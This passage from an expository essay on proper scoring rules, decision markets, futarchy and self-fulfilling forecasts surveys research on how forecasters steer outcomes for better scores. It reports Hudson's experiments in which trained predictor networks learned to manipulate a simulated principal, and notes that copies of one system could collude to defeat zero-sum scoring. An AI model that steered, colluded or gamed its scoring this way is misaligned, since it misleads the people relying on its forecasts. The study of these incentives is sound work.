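The average payment is $156 in every row. With 1% exploration, the adviser gets less than half of that average 99% of the time, so an adviser who dislikes risk may value the work far below its average pay. The principal also needs enough money to cover the much larger payment due the other 1% of the time.

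Chen and colleagues show that a budget sets the smallest probability the principal can give any action. This minimum is the largest possible payment before the division, divided by the budget. If the payment can reach $100 and the budget is $5,000, every action needs a probability of at least 2%. With 20 actions, the principal would then pass over its favourite 38% of the time. If the probability of any action fell towards zero, the principal's worst possible loss would grow without limit.

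In the table, 1% exploration lowers the chance of success by only a quarter of a percentage point, but exploration can be unacceptable when one of the actions might kill someone. The principal must also follow through when it draws a bad action, even though it would rather take a good one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who has to be willing to hire the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". If advisers expect the manager to redraw if the slower developer comes up, they know their forecast for that developer won't be scored, and they can again gain by talking down an action.

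Trading adds a practical difficulty, because contracts in such a market need either variable payouts or large deposits. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes running these markets with traded securities that have the same expected payoff. This makes the market easier to use, but the principal must still randomise.

### Paying the adviser a share of the result

A principal who will not randomise can ask for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every action. Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends one action and predicts its result, and a principal who always follows the recommendation. The simplest payment is a fixed share of the principal's gain, which gives the adviser an incentive to recommend the action with the highest expected result.

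Selling the adviser shares at rising prices reveals how good it expects the result to be, which a fixed share doesn't. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents and so on. An adviser that expects a 50% chance of success buys 50 shares, because any further share would cost more than it is worth. The shares cost $12.75 and pay $25 on average, a profit of $12.25. If the adviser instead recommended an action with a 25% chance, it would buy 25 shares and expect a profit of only $3. The adviser therefore recommends the action it thinks is best, and the number of shares it buys shows that action's expected value.

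Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, a rule of this kind can't strictly reward honesty about anything in the forecast except the expected value of the result. If a rule paid more on average for a safe project than for a gamble with the same expected value, it would still pay more for the safe project when that project was slightly worse, and the adviser would recommend the worse project. Two projects with the same expected value must therefore pay the adviser the same on average.

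This hides risks that the principal may care about. The adviser buys the same number of shares for a certain return of $1 million as for an even chance of $2 million or nothing. If the principal dislikes risk, it can define the shares in terms of its utility instead of money, and the adviser will take the risk into account when recommending. But the principal still learns only the expected utility, not, for example, the probability of losing everything.

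To pay in shares, the principal must be able to measure what it values. A company with a share price can do this approximately, but a hospital or a government will find it harder. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes the principal's preferences or its ability to report them.

With several experts, the same logic rules out short-selling, because anyone who profits from failure has a reason to recommend actions that are likely to fail. It also means an expert with nothing useful to add can still expect a positive payment, whereas someone who agrees with the current price in an ordinary prediction market earns nothing on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's stake in advance, according to how much the principal would pay for that expert's information.

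They also describe an exception, in which one expert knows the best action and the principal is sure to follow that expert's recommendation. A second expert then can't affect the choice, so the principal can pay the second expert an ordinary Brier score for predicting the result. An organisation could create these conditions by having different people recommend actions and forecast their effects, but only if the forecasts have no influence on the recommendations.

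### Adding a small reward for accuracy

The principal can learn more if it already knows that the actions are not too similar. Boeken and colleagues consider a principal whose utility U lies between 0 and 1, and who knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. It pays

U + Δ · S′

where S′ is a strictly proper score for the action taken, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The accuracy reward can never exceed Δ, while recommending a worse action costs the adviser more than Δ in expected utility. The adviser therefore makes sure that the principal takes the best action, and then does best by reporting the whole distribution of results for that action honestly.

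This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which covers rules that must work for every possible belief. Knowing the gap excludes the beliefs for which an accuracy reward would distort the recommendation.

Suppose a risky operation has an even chance of bringing a full recovery, worth 1, or no improvement, worth 0. A safe treatment is certain to bring a partial recovery, worth 0.45. The real gap in expected value is 0.05 in favor of the operation. Let S′ be 1 minus half the sum of the squared errors for the three outcomes. An honest adviser's expected S′ is then 0.75 for the operation and 1 for the safe treatment. The table shows the adviser's expected payment for two values of Δ.

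| Δ in the payment | Operation | Safe treatment | Adviser prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.49 | Operation |
| 0.30 | 0.725 | 0.75 | Safe treatment |

If the principal overestimates the gap, the adviser may recommend the worse treatment. If it chooses a small Δ to be safe, the incentive to be accurate weakens. With Δ = 0.04, reporting a 60% chance of full recovery instead of 50% lowers the adviser's expected score by only 0.0004. The principal also needs to know the gap between the actions before it asks for advice, but that gap is often what it wanted the adviser to estimate.

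### Scoring predictors against one another

An adviser steers the principal toward certain actions because their outcomes have less entropy than those of other actions. Two predictors who forecast the outcome of the same action face the same entropy, so subtracting one score from the other cancels that entropy. Hudson uses this to build a fix that requires neither random choices nor a measure of the principal's utility.

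Each predictor's payment is its own score minus the average score of the others, where an ordinary strictly proper rule that treats all outcomes alike sets the scores. With two predictors, A's expected payment is B's divergence minus A's. The payments always sum to zero. In the simplest version, the principal takes the action that received the most favourable forecast from any predictor.

In the first example, if both predictors are honest, the principal takes the better action and both have an expected score of zero. Suppose A reports 0.2 for this action instead of 0.5. B's honest report of 0.5 is more favourable, so the principal still takes the action, and A loses 0.3² = 0.09 to B in expectation. If A instead reports 0.6 for the worse action, whose real chance is 0.25, the principal takes that action and A's expected loss is 0.35² = 0.1225.

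If both predictors give falsely low forecasts for the better action, the principal takes the worse one and both predictors expect a score of zero. Either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth, so joint lying is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that with two or more predictors who all know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the principal takes its most preferred action and gets honest forecasts for it. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can guarantee these results.

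The incentive to be honest about the other actions is weaker. A predictor can lie slightly about an action that nobody takes without lowering its score, but a large lie is risky because another predictor can exaggerate that action's merits just enough to get it taken and then outscore the liar, whose error is larger. The principal can strengthen the incentive by randomising over a few actions. It can leave out any action that it would never want to take, which Chen and colleagues' method does not allow.

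The principal can handle a long list of possible actions by dividing it in half, asking for forecasts conditional on choosing from each half, keeping the better half and repeating. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation. A neural network with random weights determined the probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, given eight variables describing the situation. A simulated principal chose actions at random, favouring those with higher predicted utility. Hudson trained the predictors with the logarithmic score. The training accounted for how each forecast changed the principal's choice, so it directly rewarded manipulation.

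A predictor trained alone became the most accurate on the actions the principal took, because it steered the principal towards actions whose outcomes were easy to predict. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility both kept rising. These differences were statistically significant.

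In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the principal. He compared zero-sum training with ordinary training that no longer counted the predictor's effect on the principal's choice. Zero-sum training removed the manipulation faster and more completely when the two competing forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off. When the two forecasts were identical, it worked about as well as ordinary training, as the two methods' nearly identical training signals would suggest.

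The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the predictors have the same information. Suppose everyone knows that one action has a 50% chance of success. A knows that a second action has a 45% chance, but B believes it has only a 10% chance. If both report honestly, the principal takes the first action and both get zero. If A instead reports 51% for the second action, the principal takes it. A's error adds 0.06² = 0.0036 to A's expected penalty and B's adds 0.35² = 0.1225 to B's, so A expects to gain about 0.12. As in the solar and wind example, an expert gains by steering the principal towards the action they understand better than everyone else.

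Hudson lists unequal information as a problem for future work and considers it less worrying when both predictors are part of the same model. The experiments with randomly altered networks support this to some extent, since the predictors did not become manipulative even though their forecasts differed. But those differences were random, so the experiments don't show what would happen if one predictor consistently knew more about certain actions and could tell that it did.

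Zero-sum scoring protects the principal only if the predictors compete rather than collude. Two predictors who both understate how good the better action is get the same scores as two honest ones. If each cares only about its own score, each has a reason to betray the other. But if they share their rewards, or are copies of one system that cares about their total, neither gains from betrayal, and lying together doesn't lower that total. Any common interest in what the principal does could then determine what they report.

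### When a conditional price does not measure an effect

All these repairs assume that the choice of action carries no other information about the outcome. Markets that help make real decisions often break this assumption. Hanson calls government by such markets *futarchy*. In the usual version, traders bet on a measure of success conditional on each policy, the government adopts the policy with the best price, and bets on the other policies are void.

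The price in a conditional market estimates how often success occurs when the principal takes the action, but the principal wants to know what would happen if it took the action, and the two can be very different. The essay *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection with an example set before the 2016 US presidential election, in which a society using futarchy makes the wrong decision. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies, which have the same problem.

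Suppose a company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and only the board knows which. A healthy company has a 70% chance of making a profit, and one in trouble has a 30% chance. Replacing the chief executive would add ten percentage points in either case. Traders expect the board to replace the chief executive 90% of the time if the company is in trouble and 10% of the time if it is healthy. The correct conditional prices are then

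- if the board replaces the chief executive: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%
- if it doesn't: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

The market makes replacing the chief executive look 22 points worse, although it is ten points better. The price is still correct, because a decision to replace the chief executive would be bad news about the company.

The debate picked up again in 2025. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses vitamin D to illustrate the problem. People with high vitamin D levels live longer on average, partly because they tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Even a trader who thinks the vitamin is useless should bet that someone with a high level will live longer.

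Defenders of futarchy reply, correctly, that prices don't have to measure effects exactly, as long as the better policy has the higher price. An error that shifted every price by the same amount would do no harm, but in the example of the chief executive, the error gives the worse policy the higher price.

As a stronger defence, the principal could promise to follow the prices regardless of what it knows. Its choice would then reveal nothing about its private information, so the chief executive example would no longer apply. However, the choice could still reveal what other traders know.

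Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success. Plan B has either a 90% chance or none, with equal probability, which makes 45% on average. There is an even chance that news will reveal the truth about B before the market closes. If traders expect the principal to choose B unless the news is bad, bets on B will stand in two cases, when there is no news and when the news is good. The chance of success across these cases is

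(0.5 × 45% + 0.25 × 90%) / 0.75 = 60%

Plan B therefore trades at 60 before any news arrives, although A is the better choice on what anyone knows.

If no news comes, traders should lower B's price to 45 just before the close, but they have a reason to stop early. A trader who sells B at prices between 60 and 51 profits on average, because the principal will choose B and it will succeed only 45% of the time. If the trader pushes the price below 50, the principal chooses A, bets on B are voided, and the trader gets nothing. The price can therefore stay just above 50, in which case the principal chooses the worse plan.

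Random choice would solve both problems, as it does in Chen and colleagues' method. One proposal is to run 1,000 markets on different questions and then draw one question at random. The principal chooses the action for that question at random and pays out only on that question's bets. For the other 999, it follows the market prices and voids all bets. Because only bets on a randomly chosen action count, the price should measure the action's effect. Traders can also use the same money in every market, because at most one will pay. But each market has only a one in 1,000 chance of paying, so traders need much larger stakes to make research worthwhile, and the principal must accept a random decision on a question that may be important.

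*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes to avoid voiding bets by using a single market that covers every combination of decision and outcome, such as "the board replaces the chief executive and the company makes a profit". The price of this combination divided by the price of replacement gives the conditional probability. The paper deliberately leaves aside the debate over whether futarchy works, and its proposal would not settle that debate, since the ratio in the chief executive example would still be 44%.

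Futarchy in cryptocurrency projects has the added problem that the person who proposes an action may also try to influence the price used to judge it. Traders compare the expected value of a token if a proposal passes with its value if the proposal fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can raise the token's price if the proposal passes without creating matching value for token holders. The suggested defences rely on people to review proposals and, in some cases, to judge whether someone deserves a penalty. The post concludes that a robust version can't yet be both open to everyone and fully automatic.

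## Public forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast, such as a newspaper's warning of a bank run, can influence thousands of people, each of whom decides separately what to do. An adviser to a company or a hospital, by contrast, affects the outcome only through the action its principal takes.

Oesterheld and colleagues use this case to study what proper scoring rules reward when forecasts are public. They describe the public's reaction with a *response function* f, where f(r) is the probability of the event after the forecaster reports r. The forecaster knows this function and the principal does not. In their example, the probability of a bank run is

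f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The table shows what happens after different reports.

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | −0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | −0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The newspaper will be right if it publishes 10%, 60% or 90%, because these are the fixed points, where f(r) = r. But a report of 100% has the highest expected Brier score, so a newspaper that cared only about its score would falsely announce that a run was certain, which would raise the chance of one to 94.6%.

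### When an accurate forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. The first formal replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that lead voters to support the predicted winner or the predicted loser.

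Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain Simon's argument with a pencil and a square. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the outcome it produces, both from 0 to 1. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal. A response curve begins on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If it is drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal, so a continuous response function always has a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for any finite number of outcomes.

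There may be several fixed points, as in the bank example. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is only one if changing the forecast by any amount changes the resulting probability by at most L times that amount, for some constant L below 1. If there were two fixed points, the distance between them would have to be at most L times itself, which is impossible. The bank example doesn't meet this condition, because near 60% each extra percentage point in the forecast adds about 1.2 points to the chance of a run.

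Finding a fixed point is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how much the public believes the forecast. He also finds that when people copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and fully believe the forecaster, an accurate public forecast can be possible even if an accurate private one is not.

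The existence result also has limits. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

An abrupt reaction to a forecast can make every possible forecast inaccurate. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0%, and any forecast of 50% or less makes it 100%.

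*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can still achieve a weaker kind of accuracy by randomising. Suppose the Covid forecaster publishes 50% or 51% with equal probability. The average forecast is 50.5%, and outbreaks follow half of the forecasts, so they pass any accuracy test that treats 50% and 51% almost alike. Perdomo's method can learn such forecasts from experience without knowing the response function, no matter how abruptly people react. With n observations, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

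This does not much help someone who reads a single forecast. An outbreak always follows a forecast of 50% and never follows a forecast of 51%, so each published forecast is off by about 50 percentage points.

### Gaining points by making the event more predictable

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, has a simpler model with only one fixed point. Without a forecast, the event has a baseline probability p. After a report r, the probability moves a fraction α of the way from p towards r:

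f(r) = (1 − α)p + αr

Chan calls this *drift*. It could describe a forecast of high inflation that leads people to buy goods early, which pushes up prices.

If the baseline probability is 0.8 and a report r moves it one fifth of the way towards r, the event's probability becomes f(r) = 0.64 + 0.2r, and the only fixed point is 0.8. The table splits the expected Brier loss into entropy (the event's unpredictability) and divergence (the report's error).

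| Report | Resulting probability | Entropy | Divergence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.1716 | 0.0064 | −0.1780 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0 | −0.1600 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.1476 | 0.0064 | −0.1540 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.1344 | 0.0256 | −0.1600 |

A report of 0.9 gets the highest expected score. It raises the event's probability to 0.82, so it is wrong by 0.08, which lowers the expected score by 0.0064. But an event with a probability of 0.82 is easier to predict than one with a probability of 0.8, and the lower entropy raises the expected score by 0.0124. The net gain is 0.006. A report of 1.0 is wrong by 0.16 but scores as well as the accurate report of 0.8.

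In this example, any small enough exaggeration lowers the forecaster's expected loss. Reporting 0.8 + d changes the expected loss by −0.12d + 0.6d². The first term comes from making the event more predictable. The second is mostly the penalty for inaccuracy, and it is negligible compared with the first when d is small. The expected loss is lowest at d = 0.1.

When the baseline is below 0.5, the same motive leads the forecaster to report too low a probability. A slight change in the probability leaves the entropy almost the same only at exactly 0.5. The forecaster exaggerates more as the report's influence grows. With a baseline of 0.8, the best report is 100% once the probability moves at least two sevenths of the way towards the report.

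A forecaster can earn a good score by matching its report to the world, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by making the world easier to predict, which they call *steering*. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post on the same problem, suggests that the influence of predictions on outcomes could explain some human overconfidence. If confidence helps people succeed, the most useful level of confidence may be higher than the accurate level.

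The public can also react against a forecast. In Chan's second model, *reversion*, a confident forecast moves the probability towards 0.5, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. With a baseline of 0.8 and Chan's formula for this effect, the fixed point is about 0.73, but the best report under the Brier score is about 0.68. Here the forecaster understates its confidence because reporting 0.68 keeps the probability at 0.76, which makes the result easier to predict than at the fixed point.

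### Auditing the forecaster

Chan proposes auditing the forecaster and penalizing one who fails. The chance of failing grows with the distance between the report and the baseline p. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, no finite penalty makes reporting the baseline optimal, unless the baseline is 0, 0.5 or 1, because the expected penalty for a tiny exaggeration is too small to cancel the gain from steering. In the drift example, the best report is still 0.81 with an expected penalty of 5.4(r − p)², more than five times the Brier score's own penalty for error.

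Chan therefore drops the scoring rule and pays the forecaster a fixed salary minus the audit penalty. The penalty is then the only part of the pay that depends on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting p exactly.

The auditor must already know roughly what p is, a weakness Chan acknowledges. An inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one, and an auditor who could always tell them apart would have little need for the forecaster. Documents can help an auditor check human experts. If a financial institution records 80% internally but reports 90% publicly, an investigator can find the discrepancy without knowing the right answer. Chan doubts that a principal could impose an equivalent penalty on an algorithm.

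The audit also rewards the wrong report if people react against forecasts. In the reversion example, the salaried forecaster reports the baseline of 0.8, and publishing that report lowers the probability to 0.69. The 0.8 is an honest forecast of what would have happened without publication, but it misleads people deciding what to do now.

### How inaccurate the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues work out the error for proper scoring rules in general. As before, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the probability is p. A forecaster who reports r and causes a probability of f(r) has an expected score of

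G(r) + G′(r) · (f(r) − r)

At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, the slope of this expression is zero. This gives the error:

r − f(r) = f′(r) · G′(r) / G″(r)

Here f′ measures the forecaster's influence, G′ is the gain from a more favourable probability, and G″ measures how heavily the rule penalises small errors. For the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(r) · (r − 0.5). In the drift example, this equals 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is the error shown in the table.

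The error is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or G is flat there. For a response function drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that either holds at a fixed point is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. No strictly proper rule avoids this problem. For every such rule and every fixed point inside the range, they construct a response function with that single fixed point for which some other report scores better.

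The formula also implies that if the slope of f stays between −L and L, the best report is wrong by at most L/2 under the Brier score and at most about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. If L is below 1, dividing either limit by 1 − L gives the greatest possible distance between the best report and the fixed point. For example, if a change in the report moves the outcome's probability by at most a tenth as much, L is 0.1 and the best report under the Brier score is wrong by at most five percentage points.

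To see how large the errors are with more outcomes, the researchers simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under a version of the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and found the best report for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. The average error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and resulting distributions. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven gives an error of about this size. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. On average, the best report was 0.152 away from the fixed point.

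The simulated forecasters were very influential, with an average L of roughly 0.56, so we can infer little from the results about a forecast that most people ignore. The error correlated more strongly with the distance between the fixed point and a uniform distribution (0.41) than with the strength of influence (0.31). The incentive to steer is greater when one outcome is already likely, because a small push towards it reduces the entropy more.

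### Rules that penalise errors more steeply

Under the error formula, a scoring rule keeps the error small if G′/G″ is small everywhere. One such rule has G′(r) = e^(Kr) with K large. Then G″(r) = K · e^(Kr), so G′/G″ is 1/K at every report. The error is therefore at most L/K, which the principal can make as small as it likes by raising K.

In the drift example, L is 0.2, so setting K to 20 reduces the error to 0.01. The best report falls from 0.9 to 0.8125, and the resulting probability is 0.8025.

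This rule makes the stakes very uneven. The penalty for a given misreport is proportional to e^(Kp), so with K = 20 it is about 8.9 million times as large when the probability is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI model trained with such a rule might predict much less accurately in the low-stakes range. They also prove that any rule that guarantees a small error for every response function with a given L must have stakes that become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

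With three outcomes, even unlimited stakes are not enough. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the possible forecasts form a triangle, rather than the line segment they form with two outcomes. G is then a surface above the triangle, with level curves like the contour lines on a map. All honest forecasts on the same level curve have the same expected score.

Suppose the forecaster moves its report along a level curve, and the public reacts in a way that moves the true distribution uphill, towards a higher G. The report now differs from the truth mostly in the direction in which the surface is level, so the error lowers the score only slightly, while the uphill movement raises it. Making the surface steeper increases both the gain and the loss, so it doesn't remove the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule has some level curve that bends gently enough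 for this strategy to work.

The smallest error that a rule can guarantee is therefore at least proportional to L when L is small. Raising the stakes cannot eliminate this error, but the constant in the proof is only about 0.013, so the theorem does not exclude a rule whose errors are small enough to ignore in practice.

### Choosing between several accurate forecasts

Even a forecaster that reports only fixed points may prefer some to others. At a fixed point the divergence is zero, so the expected score equals G, which is highest where the outcome is most predictable. Since G is convex, a fixed point that lies between two others cannot have the best score.

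In the bank example, the Brier score makes the forecaster prefer 10% or 90% to 60%. The forecaster is indifferent between 10% and 90%, although 10% probably leads to a quiet week and 90% to a bank run. If the upper fixed point were at 95% instead, its expected score would be −0.0475, and the forecaster would strictly prefer the forecast that makes a run likely.

An exponential rule breaks the tie. The version above always favours the highest fixed point, and the mirrored version, with G′(r) = −e^(−Kr), favours the lowest. A principal who knows that a bank run is the bad outcome can choose the second version and get a report close to 10%. But that version rewards accuracy most near 0% and very little near 100%, where a warning would matter most.

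Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more cautious policy of asking only questions that have a single, desirable fixed point. They also discuss training methods that lead to fixed points without rewarding the predictor for choosing between them. But a principal who doesn't know the response function often cannot tell how many fixed points a question has.

### Forecasting each possible reaction

Boeken and colleagues avoid having to find a fixed point by asking for conditional forecasts. In the Covid example, the forecaster gives a large outbreak a 0% chance with social distancing and a 100% chance without it. Both forecasts are correct whether or not policymakers impose distancing after reading them.

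This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the distancing policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the principal knows only which variables can influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the conditions block every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. Climate scientists use conditional forecasts when they estimate future temperatures for several levels of emissions. Some Covid forecasters instead predicted only a short time ahead, so that new policies had little time to change the result.

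It is difficult to block every route by which a public forecast could influence a bank run. If a newspaper published separate forecasts for whether or not the central bank offers emergency loans, depositors would read both, and a high number could still frighten them into withdrawing their money. To block that route, the newspaper would have to make its forecast conditional on how many depositors withdraw, which is almost the same as making it conditional on whether there is a run.

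Conditioning a forecast ensures that there is a right answer, but giving that answer may not earn the best score. The forecaster can gain by influencing which condition occurs, as an adviser can by steering a company towards a predictable product. The principal therefore still needs a way to reward the correct forecast.

### Scoring only the error

The second remedy from Boeken and colleagues removes the reward for steering by penalising only the divergence, not the entropy. An accurate forecast, if one exists, has zero divergence, and under a strictly proper rule every inaccurate forecast has positive divergence. The remedy works even if the forecast affects the outcome in ways that the conditions don't capture.

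The principal can't observe the divergence directly, because it sees outcomes and not probabilities. It can, however, estimate it from repeated outcomes. Suppose that n outcomes follow the same report r, and the event happens in a share s of them. For the Brier score, the estimate is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

The first part is the squared difference between the report and the observed frequency, which on average exceeds the divergence because the frequency varies by chance. The second part corrects for this. The estimate can be far off in any single case, but its average is exactly the divergence, so an accurate report is optimal for a forecaster that maximises its expected score.

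The formula needs at least two outcomes. With n = 2, it becomes (y₁ − r)(y₂ − r), where each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the drift example, a report of 0.8 leads to a penalty of 0.04 if both events happen, −0.16 if only one does and 0.64 if neither does. These cases have probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, so the average penalty is zero. A report of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.0064, its divergence in the earlier table, so exaggerating no longer gives an advantage.

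The method suits a lender that forecasts defaults among many similar customers, but a particular bank faces a particular panic only once. The principal could compare two similar banks named in the same forecast, but their outcomes must also be independent once the forecast is published. If panic spreads so easily that either both banks have a run or neither does, y₁ always equals y₂. The penalty then becomes the ordinary Brier loss, (y₁ − r)², which restores the full reward for steering the outcome. Partial dependence restores some of that reward whenever the report can change how strongly the two outcomes vary together.

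Penalising only the divergence also removes any incentive to prefer one fixed point over another. In the bank example, reports of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected penalty of zero. The forecaster no longer gains points by causing a run, but it doesn't lose any either, so even a slight outside interest could decide which forecast it publishes.

### When an accurate forecast does harm

A fixed point gives readers a number they can rely on, but publishing it may not help them. Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass every test of calibration in his framework and still have the worst possible expected score. In the simplest case, the public's response makes every forecast accurate, so that f(r) = r, but a report of 50% leaves the outcome as unpredictable as it can be.

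van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, are concerned with harm to patients. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a statistical model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

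A hypothetical example shows how the model's accuracy can hide the harm. Suppose 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive that long with radiotherapy and 30% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, and now treats only patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 60%.

A model based on the old records predicts 70% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% for those with fast-growing ones. The hospital stops treating the second group, and their survival rate falls to 30%. This widens the gap between the groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better. If the groups are equally large, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 70%. Someone who monitored only this standard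 measure would conclude that the model was working well.

The forecast of 50% is now too high, as a calibration check would reveal. Correcting it makes the forecast accurate but doesn't help the patients. A forecast of 30% is a fixed point, because the hospital then withholds treatment and 30% of the patients survive. It is the only fixed point for this group. To get these patients treated, the forecaster would have to publish a false number above 60%, which both the Brier score and the divergence would penalise.

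Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration for a model that divides patients into two groups, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If the model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then the hospital either hasn't changed anyone's treatment or has changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A calibrated model that improves or harms care therefore becomes miscalibrated when the hospital starts using it.

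Hospitals sometimes want a forecast to prove false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts forecasts of death, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, with forecasts that a patient will soon return to hospital, which can lead to extra care that prevents it. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of returning without extra care and a 20% chance with it, and the hospital provides it whenever the forecast is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% then lowers the chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%, so no forecast is accurate. Publishing 40% still halves the patient's risk, because it leads the hospital to provide the extra care.

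Conditional forecasts are more useful in both cases. A doctor who reads "50% with radiotherapy, 30% without" can see the effect of the treatment, but couldn't see it from a single figure of 30%, even an accurate one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the result of each treatment when the aim is to choose between treatments. Such models need evidence about what treatment causes, and old records may not provide it if doctors gave the treatment mainly to patients who were already likely to do well.

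Van Amsterdam and colleagues would ideally test whether a forecast helps by running a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and withholds it from others. The trial compares patient outcomes in the two groups, so a forecast that came true because acting on it harmed patients would fail, however accurate it was.

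## Prediction market traders who can bring the event about

A software developer who has bet that a product will ship late can win the bet by working slowly. The developer's forecast need not influence anyone, because the developer can change the outcome after making it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product launch will succeed may encourage sabotage.

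### How control over an event raises the score

Suppose a product launch has a 0.5 probability of success, so an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.25. If the forecaster can raise the probability to 0.9 and then reports 0.9, the expected score rises to −0.09. Lowering the probability to 0.1 and reporting 0.1 also gives −0.09, so a forecaster who cares only about the score is indifferent between making the launch likely to succeed and making it likely to fail.

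The forecaster has no reason to lie, because whatever they decide to do, the event then has some probability, and a strictly proper rule gives the best expected score for reporting that probability. The principal therefore receives accurate forecasts and will see nothing wrong in a calibration check. At $100 per point, moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the forecaster's expected payment by $16, so they will do it if it costs them less than that.

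A forecaster who did not plan to bring the event about can still acquire a motive to do so after reporting. Someone who has reported 0.7 will score −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not, and so gains 0.40 by making it happen.

Some principals want forecasters to behave this way. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) consider an organiser who doesn't mind when a volunteer takes a photograph but needs to know in advance. The volunteer states the probability that she will work by day or by night, and a scoring rule rewards her according to what she then does. Oka and colleagues prove that her best declaration is always self-fulfilling if and only if the rule is strictly proper. A declaration is self-fulfilling if, having made it, she will want to act with the probabilities she declared.

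In their example, the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%. Working by day is worth 10, 5 and 0 to the volunteer in sun, cloud and rain respectively, and working by night is worth 0, 5 and 8. If she plans to toss a coin when it is cloudy, she will work by day with a probability of 80%. But if she declares 80%, a strictly proper rule with a maximum reward of 5 gives her 4.85 for working by day and 1.21 for working by night, so on a cloudy day she would skip the coin toss and work by day. Her best declaration is 90%, which will be accurate because she will work by night only if it rains.

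The reward can also distort her choice. If the maximum is 10 instead of 5, she does best by declaring 100% and working by day even in the rain. She then loses 8 on a rainy day, or 0.8 on average. Oka and colleagues prove that this kind of loss never exceeds the maximum reward.

### What a market pays for causing an event

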